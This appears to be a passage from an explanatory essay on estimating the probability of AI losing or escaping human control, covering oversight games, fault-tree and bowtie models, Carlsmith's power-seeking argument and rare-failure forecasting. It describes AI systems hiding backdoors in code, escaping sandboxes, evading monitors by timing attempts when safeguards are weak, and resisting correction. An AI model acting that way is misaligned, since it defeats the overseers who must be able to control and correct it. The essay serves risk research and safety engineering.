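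When the overseers have a very large advantage, the best number of steps approaches A × ln(10)/400, which is about nine for a general gap A of 1,500. In some of these cases, nesting raises the chance of success from about 5 percent to about 95 percent. The benefit of nesting therefore depends heavily on which side has the advantage at equal ability, which has to be measured from the games because the formula doesn't determine it.

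### What happened in the four games

The table gives the calculated success rate for each game at a general gap of 400, using whichever number of steps works best. On Chatbot Arena, a gap of that size means people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | What happens | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the overseer decides which is right. | 51.7% |
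| Mafia | Five overseers talk and vote to find the one player among them who is secretly working against them. | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | A model hides a fault in a program, and the overseer has to say whether the program contains one. | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A fictional company's AI system tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to prevent it, and a third model decides who won. | 9.4% |

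All four rates fall further as the gap grows.

Debate seems to do far better than the others, but its 51.7 percent is about what a judge would achieve by guessing in a single debate, since the judge chooses between two answers. If the best chain has more than one step, its judges are doing better than guessing, because two guessing judges in a row would both be right only a quarter of the time. Even so, a method that is right about half the time is of very little help to a developer who needs to know whether to trust a system.

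In Mafia too, if the group drew lots each day to decide whom to eliminate, the overseers would win between 37 and 47 percent of games, depending on whether the game opens with a day or a night. The model's figure is 13.5 percent. Perhaps a persuasive opponent can make a group do worse than a lottery, or perhaps the fitted lines exaggerate the danger. Either way, the Elo formula doesn't account for the overseers' option of ignoring everything they hear and drawing lots, so the success rate it predicts for them keeps falling towards zero as the gap widens.

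In Backdoor Code, the overseers did well in the games actually played. Even the strongest opponents didn't get much above a 50 percent success rate against the weakest overseers. So the 10 percent in the table must come largely from extending the lines beyond the tested models, and that extension may not hold. Many opponents lost because they couldn't produce a working fault in five tries, which counted as a failure regardless of the overseer. Stronger models produced working faults more often, but their working faults were no more likely to get past a given overseer. The steep line for opponents therefore seems to measure programming skill more than deception. It should level off once nearly every attempt works, but the 10 percent was calculated as if no line ever levels off.

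There is also a bias in the other direction, because the faults were small changes to short competition programs that a human reviewer would usually have found obvious. Engels and colleagues expect faults spread across many files of a real codebase to be much harder to detect.

The Wargames result depends heavily on the third model, a narrator that writes the story of each month and declares the winner. The narrator was always Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which declared escapes often, and about as often for weaker models as for stronger ones. Engels and colleagues tried to get stronger models to do better than weaker ones by making the game more realistic and escape harder, including by telling the narrator to be strict, but the results didn't change much. The same invented scientist appeared in about 12 percent of the transcripts. A language model that has learned from a great deal of science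 fiction may tend to write stories in which the AI escapes. Engels and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the high escape rate and treat the game mainly as a test of how inventive both sides' plans are.

The slopes, which show how much each side improves with capability, are probably more informative than the success rates. On most of the question sets in Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at persuading a judge. Wargames had a similar pattern. In Backdoor Code, extra capability helped the opponents more than the overseers. The paper recommends oversight methods that give the overseer an advantage when both sides are equally capable, and in which a more capable overseer does better. A developer could use that advice to choose between two methods without trusting the exact failure rate estimated for either.

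### Where does Tegmark's 90 percent come from?

Tegmark, the senior member of the team, posted an estimate of more than 90 percent on X on 30 April 2025, soon after the paper came out. In early May, AI Fire's newsletter *AGI is a God We Can't Control (Yet)* reported it as one author's "assessment" of the probability that a race to AGI (AI at human level in all areas) ends in loss of control of Earth. It also gave the paper's success rate of about 52 percent for Debate. A few days later, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* presented 90 percent as the result of calculations like Compton's.

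Tegmark directly connected the number to the paper in a late 2025 debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. When the host asked both men for their p(doom), Tegmark answered that the team had calculated the probability that control fails, and had found "in our most optimistic scenario that it fails 92% of the time". He then put the chance of losing control at "definitely over 90%" if companies can go on launching superintelligence without a regulator to approve it.

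The published results don't match that account. At a gap of 400, the failure rate is lowest for Debate, at 48 percent, and is 86.5 percent for Mafia, 90 percent for Backdoor Code and 90.6 percent for Wargames. In the worked example with two steps, oversight fails 42 percent of the time. Tegmark may have had a larger gap in mind, at which the failure rate in some games would pass 92 percent, but that is a more pessimistic scenario.

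The model can easily give a high or a low figure, depending on the inputs. If the two sides are evenly matched at equal ability and both slopes are 1, one step of oversight fails 91 percent of the time at a gap of 400 and 99 percent at a gap of 800. Giving the overseers a large advantage produces a low figure. The answer depends on the size of the gap to a superintelligent system and on the slopes for the oversight developers actually use, and nobody has measured either.

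Engels and colleagues are more careful than the publicity about their paper. They report that experts disagree widely about the probability of escape, and they give no value of their own. They write that their win rates would serve as an estimate once someone applies the framework to more realistic settings, such as developers' training methods or tests of safeguards meant to hold even against a hostile model. They explicitly leave open whether scalable oversight will work in the real world.

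So the paper doesn't support 90 percent as a calculated result. The number is Tegmark's degree of belief, which the research may well have influenced, and it could still be right. It is also conditional, which headlines tend to omit. In the same debate, Tegmark said he was "actually quite optimistic", because he expects both the United States and China to stop companies from building systems that nobody can control.

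### From losing a game to losing control

Engels and colleagues told the opposing models in these games to deceive because many of the models were private and couldn't be retrained. They acknowledge that this may understate what a truly adversarial system could do. It may also overstate the danger, since a model that deceives on request might never try to escape on its own. One model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, consistently refused to play Wargames, so the researchers left it out. Excluding it makes sense for measuring skill, but a probability of escape should take refusals into account.

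Chatbot ratings separate strong systems from weak ones, but they are a doubtful measure of the ability that matters. Voters respond to tone and layout as well as substance, and they can't easily tell an excellent answer from a brilliant one. If ordinary users liked a superintelligent system's answers only slightly more than its predecessor's, its rating would be only slightly higher, and it would count as easy to oversee in the model.

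Modest errors in the ratings also change the result substantially. In the worked example, an error of 100 points in the domain gap would move the chain's best success rate from 58 percent to either 41 or 72 percent. The problem is worse for very small probabilities, which are the ones a safety case would need. For a single step of oversight to have a one in a million chance of failing, the formula requires a 2,400-point advantage. Each pair of models in Wargames played 50 games, too few to confirm such a figure, so the estimate would rest entirely on the assumption that the Elo curve keeps its shape far beyond the data.

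The formula also treats the steps of a chain as independent, although Engels and colleagues ran only single steps. If two steps each succeed 76 percent of the time, the chain could succeed between 52 percent of the time (if the steps never fail together) and 76 percent (if they always do). For given odds at each step, shared weaknesses therefore raise a chain's success rate, because one failure is enough to break the chain and a second does no further harm. Shared weaknesses make safeguards that back each other up less reliable, because those safeguards protect against each other's failures only if they don't all fail at once.

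A different kind of dependence would be more dangerous. An overseer might approve a system with a subtle flaw that goes undetected in the game. As the next overseer, that system might do the job badly or dishonestly, and its chance of success would be lower than 76 percent. Researchers can't detect this problem with single-step games, because they assign the overseer to the right side at the start of each one.

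Another assumption behind the chain is that developers can choose the size of each step. A company that has trained a much stronger successor has already set the size of that step. To add a step, the company would have to build a system of intermediate ability, check it, and delay using the stronger one. If the two steps in the worked example were 100 and 300 points instead of 200 each, the success rate would drop from 57.7 to about 54 percent. If the company skipped the intermediate system, the rate would be 50 percent. If progress speeds up, the gaps between successive models might widen just when small gaps matter most for oversight.

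Even perfect figures for the games would not give the probability of an escape, because an overseer can lose a game without any AI system escaping. In Debate, for example, a loss means that a judge picked the wrong answer to a quiz question. A developer has other safeguards, and an AI system might need to get many separate actions past its overseer before people lost the ability to stop it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an overseer misses 10 percent of harmful actions, that misses are independent, and that an escape takes six misses in a row. Each attempt then has a one in a million chance of succeeding. If copies of the system make 1,000 attempts a day, the chance of an escape is about 0.1 percent a day, which gives a control half-life of a little under two years. If an escape took only one miss, it would almost certainly happen on the first day. Engels and colleagues similarly warn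 that an error rate below 1 percent in Backdoor Code could still be disastrous if the model were editing code for an organisation critical to national security.

Later research cites the paper as a study of how oversight changes with ability. *Confirmation bias* (2025) does so while examining that bias as a problem for overseers. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also does so, and describes its own work as complementary. It seeks a guarantee through conformal methods, which typically use a batch of past cases to set a cutoff that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit. This approach doesn't assume a particular curve between ability and skill. However, such guarantees usually require new cases to resemble the old ones, and cases involving a system far more capable than any before it might not.

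The models that played the games, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from 2024 and early 2025 and were several generations old by December 2026. The lines fitted to those models predict how well newer ones should oversee and evade. Researchers could now test those predictions by having newer models play the same four games and comparing the scores. If the predictions are wrong, there is little reason to trust the lines when they are extended much further, to superintelligence.

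## Can the probability be built up from causes and safeguards?

The oversight games don't measure whether a system would try to escape, or whether people could recover if it did. Probabilistic risk assessment is meant to include both. Engineers break an accident down into causes and safeguard failures, estimate a probability for each, and combine them into a probability for the accident. Rasmussen's team did this for nuclear reactors in 1975.

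### One escape, worked through

Suppose a company has an AI agent write software in a sandbox for a year, and an analyst wants to know the probability that the agent escapes human control in that time. All the figures in this example are invented.

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. Here the top event is a containment failure in which the agent gets a copy of itself onto an outside computer. The analyst finds two routes to it:

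- The agent makes one attempt to get out (10 percent chance during the year), the sandbox has a usable flaw at that moment (5 percent), and the monitoring system misses the attempt (20 percent).
- An employee gives the agent outside access by mistake (4 percent), and the agent uses it to copy itself (5 percent).

Every step in a route has to happen for that route to work, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the steps. This gives 0.1 percent for the deliberate route and 0.2 percent for the accidental one. Either route is enough to cause a containment failure, so the total probability is 1 − (1 − 0.001)(1 − 0.002), or just under 0.3 percent. Adding probabilities this small gives almost the same answer.

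An event tree runs forwards from the containment failure and splits wherever events could go either way.

| Does the company notice within a day? | Can people remove every copy? | Chance, given a containment failure |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (90%) | Yes (99%) | 89.1% |
| Yes (90%) | No (1%) | 0.9% |
| No (10%) | Yes (80%) | 8.0% |
| No (10%) | No (20%) | 2.0% |

The agent escapes human control if people can't remove every copy, which happens after 2.9 percent of containment failures. Multiplying this by 0.3 percent gives about a 1 in 11,500 chance of escape for the year.

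A bowtie diagram puts the fault tree on the left and the event tree on the right, joined at the top event. Barriers that prevent the top event, such as the sandbox and the monitor, go on the left, and those that limit the damage, such as quick detection, go on the right. The diagram shows that a company can reduce the risk from either side. Halving the chance of a containment failure has the same effect on the final probability as halving the chance that a containment failure becomes an escape.

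Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so an analyst can run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each input from a plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. An analyst can work through a small case by hand. Suppose the analyst is unsure about the three figures in the deliberate route, and thinks each is equally likely to be a third of the value above, that value, or three times it. There are 27 equally likely combinations, and the chance of a containment failure ranges from 0.2 to 2.9 percent across them. The median is still 0.3 percent, but the mean is 0.5 percent, because the pessimistic combinations add more risk than the optimistic ones remove. The chance of an escape has a median of 1 in 11,500 and a mean of about 1 in 6,900.

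The simulation shows how uncertainty about the inputs affects the output. It can't show that a range is wrong or that the analyst forgot a route, so the analyst still has to add the possibility of argument failure.

### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards is correct only if the failure of one does not make the others more likely to fail. If three independent safeguards each fail once in 100 times, all three fail together once in a million times.

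If 5 percent of each safeguard's failures come from a common cause that disables all three, that cause occurs with probability 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000. Independent failures add less than one in a million, so the risk is about 500 times higher than the result of multiplying the three failure probabilities.

Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the simple estimate to one in 100 million, but the actual risk would stay at about 1 in 2,000. Reducing the shared portion from 5 percent to 1 percent would lower the risk to about 1 in 10,000. A company in this position should put more effort into making its safeguards different from each other than into adding more.

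AI safeguards can easily share weaknesses. The overseer may be a copy of the model it watches, and the monitor and the off switch may run on the same servers. Unlike a reactor, an AI system can also wait until several safeguards are weak at once.

In the example above, the agent makes its attempt at a random moment, when there is a 1 percent chance that the sandbox has a flaw and the monitor would miss the attempt. Suppose instead that the agent can recognise when both conditions hold, and that conditions change independently from day to day. The chance that both hold on at least one day in a year is 97 percent. If there is a 10 percent chance that the agent is disposed to take the opportunity, the probability of escape by the deliberate route rises from 0.1 percent to nearly 10 percent, even though the safeguards are no less reliable.

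### The 2026 bowtie study

A June 2026 bowtie study estimated a 12.8 percent chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90 percent interval of 11.3 to 14.4 percent. The figure is for civilisation as a whole, not for one system.

The left side of the bowtie has six threats, each with two or three preventive barriers. The table gives the study's most likely values and the result of multiplying them.

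| Threat | Starting probability | Chance that all its barriers fail | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Seeking power and resources | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| Pretending to share human goals | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Values that people can no longer correct | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Disabled off switches | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| Malicious use by people | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

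The right side shows six consequences: infrastructure collapse, economic breakdown, shortages of basic resources, permanent lock-in of non-human values, human marginalisation or extinction, and failures that cascade around the world. Each has its own barriers, such as emergency shutdown procedures.

The inputs came from existing books, papers and surveys. For many of them the source contained no suitable number, so the study inferred one. For example, it put the chance that a sandbox fails at 60 percent, partly based on role-playing exercises in which one person played an AI and tried to persuade another to let it out. The study then gave each input a triangular distribution, in which the probability rises in a straight line from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls in a straight line to the highest. The simulation drew from these distributions 1,000 times.

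The simulation adds little to its inputs. Multiplying and adding the most likely values by hand gives 12.4 percent, so the simulation raised the answer by less than half a percentage point. The increase comes mainly from several ranges that extend further above the most likely value than below it.

The narrow interval is misleading because the simulation drew every input independently, so high values for some inputs usually cancelled out low values for others. The total is 4.3 percent if every input is at the optimistic end of its range, and 30 percent if every input is at the pessimistic end. Errors in the same direction are quite likely because several threats share the same barriers. Techniques for keeping AI systems aligned with human goals, for instance, are a barrier against three of the six threats.

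The study's own sensitivity analysis also shows a wider range. Setting the starting probabilities of all six threats to the ends of their ranges gave results of 8.2 or 17.9 percent. Doing the same for alignment techniques gave 11.5 or 14.1 percent. Varying international governance or off switches changed the result by 5 or 6 percent of its value, and varying access controls changed it by about 4 percent.

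The structure of the model affects the answer as much as the numbers do. Malicious use has the lowest starting probability but the second-largest contribution, because the study lists only two barriers against it. A third barrier that failed half the time would halve its contribution. It is also doubtful whether this threat belongs in the total, since the study describes it as people turning an aligned AI into a weapon, and a system that obeys a criminal hasn't escaped human control. Sandboxes appear only as a barrier against self-improvement, so if every sandbox always failed, the total would rise only from 12.4 to 13.5 percent, an implausibly small increase.

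The study also calculates an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, and takes this as a sign that society could limit the damage in most cases. The low score is not evidence that a loss of control would be mild, because the formula multiplies severity by the 12.8 percent chance that people lose control, even though the study describes the result as the severity if they do. Without that multiplication, the listed inputs give about 14, which exceeds the scale because the formula adds up six consequences that could all happen together.

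The result's agreement with expert surveys also means little, because the study derived several inputs from those surveys. The study's most useful feature is that it lists every input, so anyone can find the problems above with a calculator.

### How AI differs from a reactor

An engineer can draw a power grid as generators, lines and circuit breakers, find the failure rate of each part, and combine the rates. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues point out that a neural network doesn't divide into parts like these. It learns how to make decisions in training, few people can interpret how it makes them, and the process may change with the next update. It can also fail in ways the diagram doesn't include.

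The proposed adaptation makes three main changes. First, assessors work through a taxonomy of the AI system's aspects, such as its capabilities, knowledge of dangerous subjects and available tools, instead of a parts list. Second, they trace how each aspect could lead to harm in society, reasoning forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. Third, they place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

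Broad bands reflect uncertainty better than a figure like 12.8 percent, but they can become too broad to help. If an escape requires three steps, and assessors know the probability of each only to within a factor of ten, the product of the three probabilities could vary by a factor of 1,000. The project's website, PRA for AI, lists several other limits. Assessors may judge the same scenario differently, the examples in the workbook may anchor their thinking, and AI may advance too quickly for them to finish a thorough assessment. The method may also miss risks nobody has foreseen.

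Some accidents happen without any part breaking. Suppose a monitor correctly flags an agent's behaviour, but the employee who receives the alert assumes that another team is dealing with it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a branch of safety engineering used to find problems like this. In this approach, a controller has to keep a system within its limits, and analysts look for ways that control could fail. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay based on a 2026 talk by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, similarly argues that no disaster has a single root cause. This kind of analysis could add missing branches to a fault tree, though it doesn't supply their probabilities.

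*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers need both scenarios, to avoid leaving out routes to harm, and estimates, to weigh one risk against another. Developers mostly publish tests of what their models can do, but a test score is only an input to a risk estimate and doesn't give the chance of harm or its size.

Touzet and colleagues reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with deterministic guarantees. A deterministic guarantee rules out an accident under specified conditions, however likely those conditions are. For example, a regulator might require that a reactor stay cool after any one pump fails, regardless of how often pumps fail. They recommend the same combination for AI, with guarantees for the most severe risks.

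Such guarantees are difficult for AI because developers can't yet prove much about how a large neural network will behave. They can prove more about the things around it. A computer with no network hardware can't send a copy of a model over the internet, however clever the model is. But that doesn't stop an employee from carrying the files out of the building. Touzet and colleagues want more research into AI systems whose safety people can verify. In the meantime, a company could use guarantees to rule out some branches of a fault tree and estimate probabilities for the rest.

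SaferAI, the organisation where most of that team works, has built probabilistic models of AI-assisted cyberattacks and planned to extend the method to loss of control. A commenter in an online discussion of those models questioned whether breaking the problem into small parts improves the estimate. The commenter argued that in nuclear safety much of the estimate comes from the model, but that for cyberattacks and loss of control it might be better to ask experts directly about the outcome, because they could consider things that a rigid model leaves out. If experts agree on every small question and still disagree on the total, they must disagree about the model.

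The SaferAI modeller replied that people find narrow questions easier to answer, and that an explicit model shows where the risk comes from. But the modeller agreed that loss of control is very different from the nuclear case, and said SaferAI was now taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control. This is a significant concession, because SaferAI's main argument is that AI should follow nuclear safety in putting numbers on risk.

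### Arguments in steps

For years, philosophers and forecasters had made arguments that list the conditions for a disaster and multiply their probabilities. Such an argument is an event tree with a single path, even if no one draws the diagram. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* makes the connection explicit by treating one such argument as a probabilistic model.

That argument comes from Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), a report first released in April 2021, covers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some powerful tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. Each probability below assumes the earlier premises are true.

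| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them. | 80% |
| Building aligned systems is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great harm. | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% |
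| That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

The product of the probabilities assigned to the six premises is about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to above 10 percent, apparently without publishing new figures for the premises.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they reflect doubts about whether anyone could build such systems or would want to. A reader who considers the first two premises settled gets about 10 percent from the remaining four.

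The fifth premise is the closest to an escape from human control. People might prevent it through what Carlsmith calls "correction", which means noticing that a system is seeking power and stopping it. This could be as easy as shutting down a system that has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, or as hard as removing copies from an unknown number of computers. Early failures could warn people in time. But Carlsmith doubts that a decline in such warnings would show the problem was solved, because more capable systems would be better at predicting which attempts people would detect. For example, training a model not to lie might teach it to avoid only the lies that people can catch.

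Even this premise, like the 5 percent, is about humanity as a whole and not one system. Many systems together could take power from people without any one of them dominating, and people could also lose control of one system and later regain control.

An entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest estimated a probability of about 6 percent for an existential catastrophe through loss of control, assuming people develop AGI by 2070. It used a tree instead of a single chain, with branches for how intense the competition is, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several dominate, and whether the systems are aligned. Adding up the branches, the authors judged that 22 percent of AI catastrophes would be both permanent and due to loss of control.

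They multiplied this by a 26 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, which came mostly from a forecasting website. Forecasters there gave a 38 percent chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46 percent chance that AI would be responsible if it did. Multiplying these gives 17 percent, and dividing that by a 65 percent chance of AGI by 2070 gives 26 percent. The tree only divides up this figure, so a mistake in the figure affects everything that follows. The figure also leaves out futures in which people permanently lose control but few die.

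### Do long chains make the estimate too low?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Carlsmith's 5 percent was much too low. His *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes the method, among other things. Critics call the problem the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits a claim into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and gets a small number almost automatically. Assigning 50 percent to every step gives 12.5 percent after three steps and 1.6 percent after six.

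People also tend to forget how much the early steps should change their view of the later ones. If the first two steps happen as predicted, whoever wrote the list probably understood something, and the remaining steps become more likely. The list can also leave out other routes to the same disaster.

Carlsmith replied that the argument does need several separate claims to be true. Advanced AI has to arrive, alignment has to be difficult, and people have to fail to solve it. Reasonable people can be unsure about each claim for different reasons. Some events, such as being struck by lightning while winning the lottery, do require an unlikely combination.

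Soares recommended writing out the conditions for survival as a chain too. If survival requires three things and each has a 50 percent chance, the probability of disaster is 87.5 percent. Carlsmith answered that survival probably doesn't require everything on such a list. For example, even a research community that isn't very competent might solve the alignment problem if the problem turns out to be easy.

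Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes the earlier steps into account. Judging each step separately is the same mistake as treating safeguards with a common weakness as independent. One check is to divide the argument differently and see whether the answer changes. A version with three premises in Carlsmith's report also gives about 5 percent. This is some evidence that the length of the chain didn't determine the result, though Carlsmith knew the first answer when choosing the probabilities for the second.

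Soares and Carlsmith disagreed mainly about how hard alignment is and whether misaligned systems would go on to disempower humanity. The number of steps doesn't explain their disagreement, because both gave probabilities for the same three premises. Soares gave 85, 95 and 95 percent, for a total of 77 percent. The first premise, about timing, explains little of the gap, since Carlsmith gave it 65 percent and Soares gave it 85.

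### Why the mean matters

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates, a health economist by background, used Carlsmith's steps to argue that the risk was lower than most people thought. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree. Respondents assumed that people would build AGI and estimated the probability of each later step. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7 percent chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI.

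Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each picked one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplied the answers together. A single low answer made the result low, because no answer could exceed 100 percent and so the others could not raise the product. About half of the simulated risks were below 3 percent, while around 5 percent of them were 50 percent or higher. Bates's headline figure was 1.6 percent.

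That figure is a geometric mean of the odds, which is much less sensitive than an ordinary mean to a few very high risks. Readers pointed out that the ordinary mean of the simulations was 9.65 percent. (Random sampling should not lower the ordinary mean at all if the answers to different questions are independent, so the averages behind the 18.7 percent were probably of some other kind.)

Expected loss depends on the ordinary mean. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 90 percent chance that a type of AI system has a 0.1 percent risk of escaping, and a 10 percent chance that the risk is 50 percent. The median risk is 0.1 percent. In 1,000 separate cases with this same uncertainty, about 900 would have the low risk and produce roughly one escape in total, while the other 100 or so would produce about 50. The mean risk is therefore about 5 percent, or 51 escapes, while someone who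 planned for the median would expect one.

Bates cared more about the spread of results than about the 1.6 percent, and was right that the spread matters. If the risk is probably tiny but might be enormous, it is worth spending a lot to find out which. In the example, a good test could let developers use the system if the risk is 0.1 percent and stop them if it is 50 percent. The mean alone wouldn't show how valuable such a test is.

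The simulations also treated answers to different questions as unrelated, and Bates conceded that the method is "incredibly brittle" when they are related. People who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about the others, and their consistently pessimistic answers produce the highest risks. Mixing those answers with optimists' answers lowers the mean. Survey respondents who estimated the overall probability directly gave an average of 23.2 percent, more than twice the mean of the simulations.

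Likewise, the company with the coding agent should use the mean of 1 in 6,900 when deciding how much to spend on preventing an escape, even though the risk is more likely than not to be lower.

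## What can tests say about failures too rare to appear in them?

A developer can estimate some of the probabilities in a fault tree by running an AI system many times and counting how often it fails. For the most serious failures, the count will usually be zero. Zero failures in 1,000 runs limits how high the failure rate is likely to be, but the rate could still be above zero.

### The rule of three

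As with repeated exposures, if each run independently has the same probability *p* of failing, the chance that *n* runs all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a clean record would take a lot of luck. Statisticians often rule out any value of *p* that would give a clean record less than 5 percent of the time, so the upper bound on *p* is the value at which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

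p ≈ 3/n

After *n* test runs without a failure, the rule of three gives 3/*n* as an approximate 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. A thousand clean runs give a bound of 0.3 percent, and supporting a claim of one in a million takes about three million. The 95 percent means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would pass the test less than 5 percent of the time. The probability that this system's failure rate is below the bound may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on how likely a high rate seemed before the test. Someone who began by thinking every failure rate equally likely should, after *n* clean runs, see only about a 50 percent chance that the next *n* will be clean too.

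A system is likely to pass only if its failure rate is well below the bound. One that fails on average once in a million runs has only a 5 percent chance of getting through three million without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance, it must fail only about once in 28 million. A single failure during the test raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

The number of clean test runs required grows with planned use. If a company wants to show that the chance of any failure in its next *N* runs is below 1 percent, it has to show that *p* is below 0.01/*N*. That takes 300 × *N* clean runs, which is 300 times as many as the company plans to use.

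*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, examines this problem for systems whose allowed probability of failure is only 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ on a mission of one to ten hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this requirement would take between 30 million and 30 billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 3,400 to 3.4 million years on one machine. Butler and Finelli rejected reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, because they still need too much testing. They also rejected fault-tolerant software, in which several separately written versions back each other up, as a way around the problem because it depends on the versions failing independently.

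Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the reliability required of critical software is often near or beyond the state of the art, more often because nobody can demonstrate it than because nobody can achieve it. A program may be as safe as its makers hope even if no practical test can show it.

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of copies of a system at once. Three million short conversations are affordable, but three million day-long agent runs would take more than 8,000 machine-years.

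### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that only records "failed" or "didn't fail" throws away information, because some clean runs come closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used that information to predict failures in sets of queries far larger than the ones they tested. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability *p* that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour, for example by sampling many responses to the same query.
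2. Convert *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, about 1 query in 1,000 reaches the top score and about 1 in 100 reaches the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line to these scores against the logarithm of their rarity, and extend it to the number of queries expected in real use.

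Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect a straight line. In an invented example, the tenth-worst of 1,000 test queries has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the behaviour and the worst has a 10⁻³ chance. The exponent has halved over a tenfold increase in rarity, and a straight line on this scale means it halves again with each further tenfold increase. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have about a 3 percent chance and the worst of 100,000 about an 18 percent chance, although no query in the test had a chance above 0.1 percent.

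Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, with queries asking for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by at least three and a half orders of magnitude on average. Larger tests gave better forecasts. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

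In another experiment, more closely related to escape, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different standing instructions and then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own files elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, or 14 points when no instruction in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one. They acknowledge that choosing an option in a quiz is very different from doing what it describes.

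The forecasts reached up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but checking that would be too expensive. They also assumed that queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, May 2026), a follow-up, shows how much the forecast depends on that assumption. It applied the forecast to real user prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, by a factor of about 60 in one case chosen to illustrate a large error.

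A test can easily miss a rare kind of query, even when the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in actual use. If one query in 10,000 belongs to some unusually dangerous type, a test of 1,000 queries would probably contain none, while 100,000 queries in use would contain about ten. A trend line fitted to the test results would then describe only the ordinary queries. A better forecasting method can't fix this if the ordinary queries contain little information about the dangerous ones.

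Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model so that its worst scores would fall closer to the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. The idea is promising for small, well-defined risks, but they warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

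Importance sampling deliberately makes a rare event more common in testing, then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose a tester finds a way of generating inputs that makes every dangerous input 10,000 times as common as in normal use. If 300 out of 1,000 of these inputs cause a failure, the tester counts each failure as one ten-thousandth of a failure. From 1,000 runs, the tester therefore estimates that the failure rate in normal use is 0.3/10,000, or 3 in 100,000.

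In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared this with a method that looks inside the model. They used three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and asked how often random text of a given kind would make a model produce a particular token (a word or part of a word). They found the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000.

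The inside method, a kind of activation extrapolation, records the model's internal activity just before it chooses a token. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and combines parts from different records, so that 65,000 records yield more than 4 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the rare token. The estimate is correct only if the two parts are independent, which being uncorrelated doesn't guarantee.

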